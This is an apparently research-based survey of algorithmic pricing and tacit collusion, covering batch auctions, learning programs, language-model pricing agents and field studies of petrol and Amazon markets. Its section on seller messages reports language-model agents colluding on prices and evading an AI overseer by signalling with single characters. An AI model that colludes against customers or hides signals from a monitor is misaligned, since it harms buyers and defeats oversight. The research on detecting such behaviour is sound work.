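$$\lambda_I s - \lambda_J\,\frac{N-1}{N}(1-s) = \lambda_J\,\frac{1}{N}(1-s), \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\lambda_J}{\lambda_I+\lambda_J}.$$

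With ten investor trades for every piece of news, *s* is about 0.09, even though all firms learn the news at the same time. In a batch auction, the quoting firm can replace its offer before the interval ends, so nobody can buy at the old price. Competition then drives the half-spread to zero.

That last step assumes dealers compete. The dealer programs that Colliard and colleagues simulated did not lower their quotes when the cost of adverse selection fell, so programs like these might keep the saving.

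Evidence from markets with human or scripted traders mostly favours batch auctions. Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite laboratory experiments and simulations in which batching lowered trading costs. They also cite research on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which moved from batch auctions to continuous trading in March 2020. Spreads had been lower under batching, but so had trading volume. *Strategic Market Choice*, by Wah, Hurd and Wellman, lets simulated fast and slow traders choose between the two kinds of market. Slow traders generally did better with batching, and fast traders tended to follow them into whichever market they chose. But periodic auctions made up only about 1.5% of European trading volume in January 2019. One explanation is that exchanges profit from the race for speed by selling fast connections.

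### When some clients know more than dealers

Eibelshäuser and Smetak then add clients with private information, which changes the comparison. Suppose a seller offers two shares in a batch auction, and each buy order is a sign that the asset is worth more. The asset is worth 1 if one order arrives and 2 if two arrive. Both cases are equally likely, and the seller doesn't know which one it is in until the auction clears. All shares trade at the highest accepted offer.

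Offers of 1 for the first share and 2 for the second would break even. But the seller can raise the first offer to 1.5. If one order arrives, the seller gets 1.5 for a share worth 1. If two arrive, both shares still trade at 2, because the second offer sets the price.

Competition does not remove the markup, because a rival that undercuts the offer at 1.5 adds a share that lowers the price just when the asset is worth most. Suppose the rival offers one share at 1.4. If one order arrives, the rival earns 0.4. If two arrive, the venue fills the offers at 1.4 and 1.5, both trade at 1.5, and the rival loses 0.5 on a share worth 2. On average, it loses 0.05.

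Eibelshäuser and Smetak prove that continuous trading can therefore cost investors less than batching. This happens when investors trade often relative to the length of the batch and privately informed trades are common relative to public news. As a remedy, they propose letting traders' quotes depend on how far buy orders exceed sell orders in the auction. In the example, the seller could then ask 1 if one order arrives and 2 if two arrive.

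Nobody colludes in this model, and the sellers would charge the same markup if they met only once. The competitive benchmark for a batch auction is therefore higher than the cost of trading. A researcher who took the benchmark from a model without informed clients would mistake part of this markup for collusion.

### Eleven requests in one batch

Batching can also affect tacit collusion, because it gives a price cutter more business before its rivals can respond. In the running example, a seller that stays at 10 earns 2 on every request, while one that cuts to 9 earns 3 once and nothing afterwards.

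Now let the venue collect *k* requests, and let each quote apply to the whole batch. Each request is worth δ times the one before. If a seller earns *x* on every request in a batch, the batch is worth

$$x\,(1+\delta+\dots+\delta^{k-1}) = xS,$$

and the same profit in the next batch is worth $\delta^k$ as much. Staying at 10 is at least as good as cutting to 9 if

$$\frac{2S}{1-\delta^k} \ge 3S, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta^k \ge \frac{1}{3}.$$

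With δ = 0.9, $\delta^k$ is 0.349 for 10 requests and 0.314 for 11. The price of 10 is therefore sustainable with batches of up to 10 requests, but not with 11.

| Version of the example, δ = 0.9 | Smallest $\delta^k$ that sustains a price of 10 | Largest batch that sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 0.333 | 10 |
| Two sellers who return only to 8 after a cut | 0.5 | 6 |
| Two sellers, tick of one cent | 0.499 | 6 |
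| Three sellers | 0.556 | 5 |
| Four sellers | 0.667 | 3 |

When a batch reaches eleven requests, the two sellers can lower their price to 9 rather than 6. At 9, each earns 1.5, and a seller that cuts to 8 earns 2. The sellers can sustain a price of 9 in batches of up to 13 requests and a price of 8 in batches of any size.

Real dealers are also far more patient than this. If δ reflects only an interest rate of 5% a year, a batch would have to last more than 22 years to make the price of 10 fail. A δ as low as 0.9 would make sense if the sellers had a one-in-ten chance of never meeting again after each request. Clients who pick new dealers for every request mostly delay the next meeting, which lowers δ much less. A dealer that receives a request every five minutes would need almost an hour to collect eleven, so auctions every tenth of a second would rarely contain more than one request.

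Batching can also hurt clients. If the venue splits ties instead of using time priority, the lowest price the two sellers can be sure to undercut rises again by one tick, so they can hold the price at 8 instead of 7 without a threat.

Batching also gives learning programs fewer rounds. If ten requests make one batch, a program that updates once per auction updates a tenth as often. Each result averages ten trades, which would make up for the lost rounds if the trades were independent. But all trades in a batch involve the same asset at the same moment, so they tend to make or lose money together, and a program may learn little more from one batch than from one request.

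### The nearest experiment with learning sellers

No published experiment seems to compare continuous and batch trading with learning dealers, so the claim that batching reduces collusion among them rests on theory.

In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee (2023) tested a related idea in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. An operator asks buyers to commit to purchases below the recent price and pools these commitments into one block. A seller that undercuts by at least three price steps can win the block and keeps it for a limited time, whatever its rival does. The remaining customers choose between the sellers as before. Like a large batch, the block guarantees the price cutter some business before retaliation can hurt it.

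Banerjee trained 100 pairs of deep Q-networks with the block and 100 without it. The networks received no information about the block, so they could respond only to its effect on their profits. Without the block, they charged 1.65 on average, 11.8% above the competitive price. With it, they charged 6.2% above the competitive price, closing 47% of the gap. When the sellers had different costs, the block closed about 36% of the gap.

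Banerjee then forced a trained program to cut its price enough to win the block. The cut lost money overall in the ordinary market but was profitable in the market with the block, because the block reduced the price cutter's losses during the price war that followed. This is good evidence that protecting a price cutter can lower the prices that programs learn to set.

It is less clear that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. They cut their prices after a rival's cut and raised them after a rival's increase, as a colluding seller would, but Banerjee defined all six of their possible moves relative to the rival's current price. A program that always matched its rival would also follow it up and down, without having learned to punish.

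### One price for every seller

The argument about eleven requests assumes that each seller can serve the whole batch and is paid the price it quotes. When capacity is limited, a uniform price can make collusion easier. Suppose a batch contains ten requests, buyers will pay up to 10, and each seller can fill at most seven requests at a cost of 6 each. Seller A quotes 6 and seller B quotes 10. A fills seven requests, B fills the other three, and every buyer pays 10, the higher of the two quotes.

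A earns 28 and has nothing to gain by changing its quote, because it already sells all it can at the highest possible price. B earns 12. If it quotes 7, 8 or 9, it sells the same three units at a lower price. To sell more, it would have to match or undercut A, which would push the price to 6 or below. The price of 10 is therefore a one-shot equilibrium.

In a discriminatory auction, where each seller is paid the price it quotes, A would earn nothing by quoting 6. If both sellers quoted 10, they would earn 20 each, but a seller that cut its quote to 9 would fill seven requests and earn 21. The sellers would need the threat of a price war to stay at 10.

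*Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (Fabra, 2003) extends this reasoning to buyers who purchase less as the price rises, which makes high prices harder to sustain than in the example. Two equal sellers then need a threat of punishment under both formats. The harshest believable punishment leaves them with the same profit either way, but the uniform price reduces the gain from cheating. One seller quotes so low that undercutting it would be pointless, and this costs the seller nothing because its rival's quote sets the price. The two swap roles in the next auction, so they take turns selling more. For a given δ, they can sustain profits at least as high as in a discriminatory auction, and sometimes higher.

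The difference disappears if one seller can serve the whole market, as in the original example, so it would matter little for a single bond request that any dealer on the panel could fill. *Tacit collusion and capacity withholding in repeated uniform price auctions* reaches a similar conclusion for sellers who choose both their price and how much to offer, and adds that they may have to hold back some capacity to keep the price at the monopoly level.

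### Learning generators in an electricity auction

Electricity markets are the clearest case of large, repeated batch auctions, because the same few generators bid against each other in one delivery period after another. Fabra wrote just after England and Wales had switched from a uniform price to a discriminatory auction, a change the regulator expected to lower prices.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, let four learning generators compete in a simulated uniform-price market. Power lines connect seven locations, and each location has its own price because the lines cannot always carry enough cheap power to it. The generators can supply 157 megawatts in total, and customers need a fixed 66, 85 or 96 megawatts. They simulated 18 markets by combining these three demand levels with three degrees of difference between the generators' costs,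 each with and without limits on the lines.

Each generator's neural network sets how steeply the generator's offers rise with its output, up to a price cap of 4,000 euros per megawatt-hour. The network's inputs include the generator's own past offers, output and profits, as well as past prices at every location, but not its rivals' offers. Each market ran for 100,000 auctions, which would take over 11 years at one an hour.

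During training, the networks that estimated future profits could use information about the whole market. These networks were switched off afterwards, and the generators never exchanged messages when bidding. But independent firms would not train their programs with this shared information, so the experiment is an imperfect test of whether separately trained programs could learn to collude.

Without line limits, prices were only modestly higher than they would be if all generators bid their costs, with no clear pattern across markets. When line limits were binding, markups were much higher and rose with demand and with the similarity of the generators' costs. Without the limits, any three generators could supply the highest demand, so no single generator was indispensable. When a line is full, one generator may be the only source of extra power for the area behind it and can charge a high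 price without anyone's cooperation.

To separate this market power from tacit collusion, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou selected three suspicious markets, all with line limits, and applied three criteria:

1. **Punishment.** In a long deviation test, they made one generator choose the offer that would earn it the most against its rivals' latest offers, auction after auction. Colluding rivals should cut their own offers for a while and reduce its profit.
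2. **Short-sightedness.** They retrained the programs with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits. If collusion depends on threats, these programs should compete more.
3. **Temptation.** They let the generators take turns choosing their best responses. Under tacit collusion, the first deviators should gain at first and end up earning less than before.

| Market with line limits | Rivals' response to a deviation | Repeated best responses |
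|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | All three cut their offers, then returned | Early gains, then generally lower profits |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three cut their offers, then returned | Early gains, then lower profits for all |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear punishment | No such pattern |

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the first two markets are consistent with tacit collusion and that the third shows ordinary market power created by the network.

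The results on the second criterion were mixed. Short-sighted programs no longer punished deviations in the two low-demand markets, but they did not reliably bid lower. Some generators' offers rose and others fell. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou still count this result as support for collusion because the punishment disappeared. But by their own definition, short-sighted programs should have bid more competitively. If offers stay roughly as high without punishment, the threat of punishment cannot explain most of the price.

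Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the rest to market power from the line limits, which is plausible, but some of it could also be collusion by mistake. In the original low-demand markets, generators could have raised their short-run profits by changing their offers. If the short-sighted programs passed up similar gains, it was not because a threat deterred them. They ran the best-response test only on the original programs. Repeating it on the short-sighted ones would help tell the two explanations apart, because a generator that is only using its market power has no better offer to switch to.

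## Language models as pricing agents

The learning programs in the experiments so far began with no knowledge of markets and needed thousands or millions of rounds to acquire any. A seller can now instead use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Its developer trains it first to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents, then to give answers people find helpful. Those documents include a lot about prices and competitors, so the model can quote a plausible price in its first round.

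In each round, a script sends the model a prompt with its goal, its cost, recent prices and profits, and its notes from the previous round. The model replies with new notes and a price. The model itself doesn't change between rounds, so its only record of earlier rounds is the text in the prompt, whereas a Q-learning program stores its experience in a table. The prompt's wording and contents therefore matter much as the learning rate and starting estimates do for Q-learning.

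Experiments with language models usually last 200 or 300 rounds, while the Q-learning sellers studied by Calvano and colleagues typically needed 850,000 to settle. A dealer who received one request for a quote every five minutes of the trading day would complete 300 rounds in about three days.

### Two prompts for GPT-4

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two language-model agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues used. The competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The agents set prices simultaneously for 300 rounds and cannot exchange messages. Each sees both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds. The prompt omits the demand formula and the fact that the competitor is also a program.

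The researchers first looked for a model that could price well without a competitor. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. GPT-3.5, two Claude models and Llama 2 never did, and Claude 2.1 ended two of its three runs by refusing to set prices. In a later test, GPT-4 reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every round.

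The main experiment ran in December 2023 and January 2024 with GPT-4. Both versions of the prompt made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. They differed only in a few phrases:

- Prompt P1 added that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability.
- Prompt P2 allowed risky or aggressive options for gathering data, and added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more.

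Both prompts produced supracompetitive prices over 21 runs each. With P2, the average price in the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and the profit gain was about 0.55. With P1, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues asked agents with either prompt whether a lower price would sell more, and all of them answered yes, so the extra fact in P2 does not explain the difference.

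When a P1 agent competed with a P2 agent, both still charged supracompetitive prices, but the P2 agent charged less and earned more. P1 therefore yields higher profits when both sellers use it, but puts a seller at a disadvantage against a rival that uses P2.

Telling the agents to care less about the future did not lower the average price, although in theory it should weaken tacit collusion. Fish and colleagues added a statement to P2 that profit received sooner is always preferable, and ran 12 more sessions in spring 2025. The average price was again 1.69, and the agents' notes were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars.

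In February 2026 they repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. The average profit gain was 0.43, well below GPT-4's gain with the same prompt. Two sellers charging 1.79 in every round would have a profit gain of about 0.89, so prices must have varied a good deal between sellers, rounds or runs.

### Does fear of a price war keep prices high?

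The agents write notes explaining their prices, which agents that use a Q-table cannot do. These explanations may not match how the agents chose their prices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether changing the notes would change the prices.

The agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were about avoiding one. The researchers picked three such sentences. They restarted each run from just before one of rounds 2 to 13, replaced one agent's plans with one of the sentences, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Across 3,024 replays, the price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. Four sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered it by 0.038. The other notes were erased in both tests, so erasing them cannot explain why the price rose in one and fell in the other.

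The text therefore raises the price, but only by 0.039, less than a tenth of the difference between the competitive and monopoly prices. The sentences about avoiding a price war raised prices more for P2 agents (0.058) than for P1 agents (0.020), perhaps because P1 agents were already pricing cautiously.

Fish and colleagues also measured how the agents responded to each other's prices. If a rival's price was 0.10 lower in one round, a P1 agent's price was about 0.01 lower in the next, and roughly half of that reduction carried over to each following round. P2 agents responded less. Fish and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with reward and punishment because it was stronger under P1, the prompt that led to higher prices.

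A response of this size would not deter a price cut, though. If both sellers charge the monopoly price and one cuts to 1.66 for a single round, that seller earns about 0.07 more in that round. If its rival then responds as P1 agents did on average, the demand formula implies that the seller loses less than 0.03 over all later rounds. A large cut might provoke a much stronger response than the average one. A deviation test would settle this, but Fish and colleagues measured only the price changes that the agents made on their own.

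The language models' behavior does not fit neatly into either explanation of high prices. The agents write that a price cut could start a price war, which is the expectation behind tacit collusion. But if the rival would hardly react, they are also failing to notice that undercutting would be profitable, which makes it collusion by mistake. The Q-learning programs could learn to expect punishment only from experience in their own market. Language models may have picked up the expectation from their training text, whether or not it holds in their market.

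### First-price auctions

Fish and colleagues then had GPT-4 agents bid in the same kind of first-price auction in which Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning programs had bid far below the item's value. Two agents bid for an item worth the same to both, either 1, 3.2 or 10 in a given run. After each auction, the loser saw the winning bid, and the winner saw the lowest bid that would have won.

Both prompts again put long-run profit first. Prompt A1 included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments and higher profits when they win, while Prompt A2 included a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Each combination of prompt and value had four runs of 300 auctions, for 24 runs in all, in March 2024.

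| Prompt | Average profit per bidder, as a share of the item's value | Average winning bid implied by that profit |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (lower bids cost less) | 11.5% | 77% of the value |
| A2 (higher bids win more) | 0.6% | 99% of the value |

The profit gain with A1 is about 0.23, compared with 0.79 for the Q-learning bidders. In the example with a cost of 6 and a client who pays up to 10, the A1 gain corresponds to a winning quote of about 6.90 instead of 6. Both reminders are true, and a seller could easily include either one without thinking of collusion.

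The A1 result also weakens the case for disclosure. The GPT-4 agents bid low even though they received the same information that had made Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs competitive. Fish and colleagues did not run the auctions without that information, so it may still have raised the bids.

### Agents that cannot see the rival's price

The closest test to a request for quote is a winner-takes-all market, where the cheaper seller serves every customer. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated two sellers in this kind of market in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, capping prices at 0.36. Competition would bring the price down to 0.126 or less.

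One study compared two ways of using a language model as a pricing agent. One agent sets a price every round after reading the full list of past prices, including its rival's. The other reads only a summary of its own results, does not see the rival's price, and every 25 rounds writes down how often it wants to charge each allowed price. Customers kept 15% of the gains from trade when two full-history agents competed and 95% when two summary agents did.

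The researchers then changed the full-history agent one feature at a time, in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues. Having it choose from a fixed list of prices, or having it state probabilities, left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the markup over the competitive price, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both lowered the markup further. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely. Nearly all of the agents' notes discussed the rival when agents could see its prices and the full history, but at most 6% did when they could see neither.

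Sealed quotes may protect clients better from language models than from Q-learning programs. Sealed quotes did not help against the dealer programs of Colliard and colleagues, which failed to learn to undercut because their results were noisy. Language models seem to keep prices high partly by reasoning about what a rival will do, which is harder when they cannot see its price.

The protection is weaker when only one agent cannot see its rival's price. In one 300-round run, a full-history agent repeatedly raised its price towards the ceiling, and the agent that could not see this price learned from its own sales to charge slightly less. The market price averaged about 0.26, twice the competitive level, and the agent that could not see its rival's price earned 71% of the profit late in the run. When both agents could see each other's prices, the market price stayed near 0.36. These runs used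 Gemini 3 Flash. In similar runs with visible prices, GPT-5.6 Terra agents also kept prices near the ceiling.

Bichler and colleagues also found a reason for firms to adopt these agents. Over 2,000 rounds, summary agents earned 71–72% of the joint profit against each of four standard learning programs, mostly by undercutting them while the programs were still exploring. Programs that use the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned are harder to exploit. One of them kept its price one or two steps below a full-history agent's and took 71% of the profit.

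### Four models in one market

Competing sellers may well use models from different developers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee put four language-model sellers into a version of the same market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The sellers see one another's past prices but cannot exchange messages. Lee ran the experiment in September 2026 with each developer's cheapest model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), set to reason as little as possible. Lee tested eleven mixes of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds.

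| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Profit gain by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | Claude 0.95, Gemini 0.88 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | DeepSeek 0.87, Gemini 0.59 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | DeepSeek 0.39, Claude 0.27 |
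| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | Gemini 0.52, GPT 0.17 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | Claude 0.25, GPT −0.32 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | DeepSeek 0.26, GPT −0.48 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | Claude 0.16, DeepSeek 0.12, Gemini 0.09, GPT −0.29 |

In 14 of 20 runs, the four GPT sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, so their negative score does not mean that they competed. Customers were worse off than under a cartel.

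Much of the result depended on the sellers' opening prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped moving, unless GPT was in the market. In four of the all-Gemini runs, the sellers settled at their opening price, far above the monopoly level. Douglas and colleagues simulated identical programs without randomness, which also got stuck at a high price, but the Gemini sellers had tried other prices before settling.

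Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets with Gemini tended to settle at high prices, and only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average of the single-model markets. That result depends on the statistical test, because none of the seven differences between mixed and single-model markets was significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

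When Gemini sellers competed with DeepSeek sellers, Gemini pushed the price up but earned considerably less. Its sellers charged 1.85 on average, while DeepSeek's charged 1.79. After round 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18% of the time. Such weak retaliation makes tacit collusion a poor explanation for these prices. Against three rivals at 2.05, a seller that cut its price to 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 in that round, and a patient undercutter could probably have kept much of this gain.

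*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found a similar pattern with models of different sizes. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, so a difference in size did little to prevent collusion. Unlike Q-learning programs, the agents could also follow plain-language instructions, and they changed their prices in response, even when told only to avoid collusion.

### Sellers that can send messages

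*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared sellers that could talk to each other with sellers that could not. Five sellers and five buyers, all run by language models, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each seller could supply one unit a round at a cost of 80, and each buyer valued a unit at 100. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair traded at the midpoint of their bid and ask. The main experiments used GPT-4.1, and others added Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both models from early 2025.

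In ten sessions, the sellers could send one message per round to all other sellers. In another ten, they could not.

| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages, with an overseer | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the CEO | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, with both | 96.16 | 450 |

When sellers could message each other, they asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, and their written plans showed more attempts to coordinate. Without messages, their plans still showed some interest in cooperating, but after the first ten rounds they did not ask for more than 90, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as the competitive price. The difference in trade prices is uncertain because the two ranges of estimates overlap.

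The benchmark of 90 is also questionable. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between 80 and 100 lets everyone trade, and 90 is only the price that splits the gains equally, so a price slightly above 90 does not prove collusion. The sellers also benefited little from coordinating. Their profits imply about 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150, so sellers that held out for a higher price lost many of their sales.

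The overseer was another language model that read the sellers' messages each round and scored them for collusion. The sellers knew about it, and their prompt included a threat that they could lose their trading licence. If the overseer gave the highest score, the sellers could send only five characters per message from then on. Trade prices fell to 86.24, although some sellers kept signalling with single characters such as a downward arrow.

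The overseer made no difference when the prompt also contained a message from the company's CEO threatening to decommission sellers that did not keep healthy profit margins. But the CEO also wrote that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades. An agent trying to please the CEO would ask for a high price even if it was not trying to cooperate with its rivals, so the price of 96 is weak evidence of collusion.

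Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a similar comparison in a pricing game with three to eight agents. All had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In one version, the agents could message each other privately, and they began to collude explicitly almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

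In the other version, the agents could not communicate directly but could see one another's prices on a public listings board. Anthropic reports that they still colluded, matching each other's prices to the penny. Matching prices alone do not show collusion, because sellers that compete down to their cost also charge the same price. Anthropic does not say how high the prices were, how many times it ran the game or which model the agents used. The article's other experiments used Claude models ranging from Sonnet 4.6 to Mythos 5.

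## Evidence from real markets

In the experiments, researchers chose the programs, set the costs and could calculate the competitive price. In a real market, they usually see only prices. They do not know which sellers use a program, how it works or what each sale costs, so field studies have to infer much of this.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority. Apps and car navigation systems show these prices to drivers. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the reports in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Their data cover every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

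No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from four aspects of each station's pricing:

- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it responded to a rival's price change
- how strongly its prices responded to the price of crude oil
- how strongly they responded to local weather

For each station, the researchers found the week in which each measure of its behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, according to a summary for competition lawyers by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023). Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software. Breaks that coincided by chance would have been spread more evenly over the three years.

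Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station with an ambitious new manager might buy the software and also raise its margin (the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price) for other reasons. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on head-office decisions. A brand that subsidises the software or trains staff to use it makes each of its stations more likely to adopt it, whatever the local circumstances. The researchers could not observe these decisions either, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy. They then estimated how adoption changed margins.

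| Stations | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| All adopters, on average | up by about 15% |
| No competitor nearby | no increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | no increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | up by almost 40% |

Margins did not rise at stations without competitors, although they should have if the software had only improved forecasts of demand or wholesale prices. This suggests that the software changed how stations competed. In an earlier working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that the highest prices at stations without competitors fell.

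The working paper found that in places with two stations that both adopted, prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or 2 euros on a 50-litre tank. It used only three measures of pricing behaviour, counted about 30% of stations as adopters and put the average increase in margins at 9%. The average therefore depends on how the researchers identify adopters. The result for two adopting stations hardly changed between versions.

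Margins in these two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted.

### What the petrol software may have learned

Once both stations had adopted pricing programs, each became more likely to follow the other's price cuts immediately, but their responses to price increases did not change. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues interpret this as tacit collusion, in which the programs learned over a year that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always follows.

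The pattern counts against collusion by mistake, in which a price cut would go unanswered. It is also more specific than the one in the Q-learning simulations, where Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a rival usually lowered its price after forced increases as well as cuts. But in the market study, the researchers identified adopters partly by how quickly they responded to rivals, so the method partly explains why adopters respond quickly. It does not explain why only their response to cuts changed.

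It is much harder to tell whether the programs learned this behaviour. A fixed rule to match any lower price at once would also produce it, and Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015. The year's delay is consistent with learning, but too short for learning from scratch. A station that changed its price 20 times a day would complete about 7,300 rounds in a year, while the sellers simulated by Calvano and colleagues typically needed 850,000. Commercial programs train on past data first, so they might need far fewer. The supplier may also have adjusted the software during the year, or station owners may have gradually given it more freedom. According to Clark and Ershov, developers say that most customers let the software run without intervention, which makes the last explanation less likely.

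Assad and colleagues never saw the pricing software used by the German petrol stations they studied. Harrington (2024) names one supplier, a2i Systems, whose product many German stations adopted. If neighbouring stations bought the same product, its developer could have designed it to soften competition. Shared pricing software for hotels and rented homes raises the same concern. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand.

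Petrol stations also know much more about each other's prices than bond dealers do. A station can see a rival's price cut within minutes and match it before many drivers have changed station. A dealer that loses a request usually does not learn the winning quote, and by then it is too late to match it. The petrol result is therefore evidence about markets with public prices and carries over poorly to sealed quotes.

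### Online sellers with different speeds

Pricing software can also raise prices without learning or collusion. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers that sell them. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week. The fastest retailers quickly responded to price changes by the slower ones. The daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one for the same products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

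A small example shows how a difference in speed can have this effect. Suppose two sellers of similar products have no costs, and each sells

$$q = 12 - 2p + r$$

units, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. Now let one seller change its price only once a week, while the other can respond at once. The fast seller's best response to a price *r* is 3 + *r*/4. The slow seller knows that a lower price will only make its rival cheaper too, so it has less reason to cut. It charges 4.29 and the fast seller 4.07. Both prices are above the competitive 4, and the fast seller has the lower price and the higher profit (33.2 against 32.1).

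Brown and MacKay fitted a richer model of this kind to their data. It implies that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and that customers lost about 4% of their gains from trade. These figures depend on the model, because the researchers never observed the same retailers changing prices at equal speed. Slow retailers may also charge more for other reasons, such as having loyal customers.

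If the fast seller in the example instead matches every price immediately, the slow seller earns *p*(12 − *p*), which is highest at 6, the price a cartel would choose. Neither seller needs to plan to collude, since the fast one only matches prices and the slow one only maximises its current profit. This is another reason for caution about the petrol stations, where matching could have been enough to raise margins.

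*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows that a fast seller can also push a learning rival to a high price. The rival here has data only on its own prices and profits, and it adjusts its price step by step towards higher profit. Against a seller that sets its price at the same time, it would end up at the competitive price. But the fast seller cuts its own price whenever the rival tries a lower one, so the rival learns that low prices attract few customers. It drifts to a high price without any information that the fast seller caused this, or even that it has a competitor.

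An investigator who examined only the learning program would find that it prices independently and looks harmless. For evidence from a real market, Brown and MacKay cite a study by Byrne and colleagues of a petrol retailer that lost its ability to observe and respond quickly to rivals' prices after a legal settlement. That study also found that differences in speed raise prices.

This mechanism works only if a seller can see a slower rival's price and respond before the rival can change it. It could work with the prices that dealers stream continuously, but not with sealed quotes for a single trade.

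Pricing rules can also drive prices up without anyone gaining. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon sellers of a book about flies. One always charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times, so each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 book passes $20 million in 52 rounds. The actual price reached nearly $24 million.

### Repricing tools on Amazon

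Many independent sellers on Amazon use commercial repricing tools. A typical tool undercuts the cheapest competitor by a small amount until it reaches a minimum price set by the seller. Some tools then stay at the minimum, while others jump back to a high price, which developers call a reset, and start again.

The running example of two sellers with a cost of 6 shows how a seller can gain by resetting its price. The sellers take turns, and one client arrives after each move. If both always undercut by 1 as long as they cover their cost, the price falls to 6 and neither earns anything. If seller A instead returns to 10 whenever undercutting would take it below 8, while seller B keeps undercutting, A quotes 10, B 9, A 8 and B 7, and then A returns to 10. Over each cycle, four clients pay 9, 8, 7 and 7, so B earns 5 and A earns 2. A earns less than B, but more than it would if both always undercut.

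Musolff studied such tools in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, using data from online sellers. Sellers that started using a repricing tool lowered their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. But when a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, its competitors' prices and the market price both eventually rose by 11.4%.

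The tools first made these markets more competitive, but developers then added resets, which undid part of the effect. Musolff's model suggests that with resets the average price over a cycle would equal the monopoly price, and that prices could rise significantly if many sellers adopted them. Cycles were still fairly rare in the data, even though the sample included only products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

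Musolff's title calls this tacit collusion, but resets work differently from the punishments in the earlier sections. Seller A responds to undercutting by raising its price, so nothing deters B from undercutting again. Prices stay high because B's rule automatically follows A's price both up and down. "Collusion by mistake" is also a poor description, because the sellers chose a feature designed to raise prices and neither program had to learn anything.

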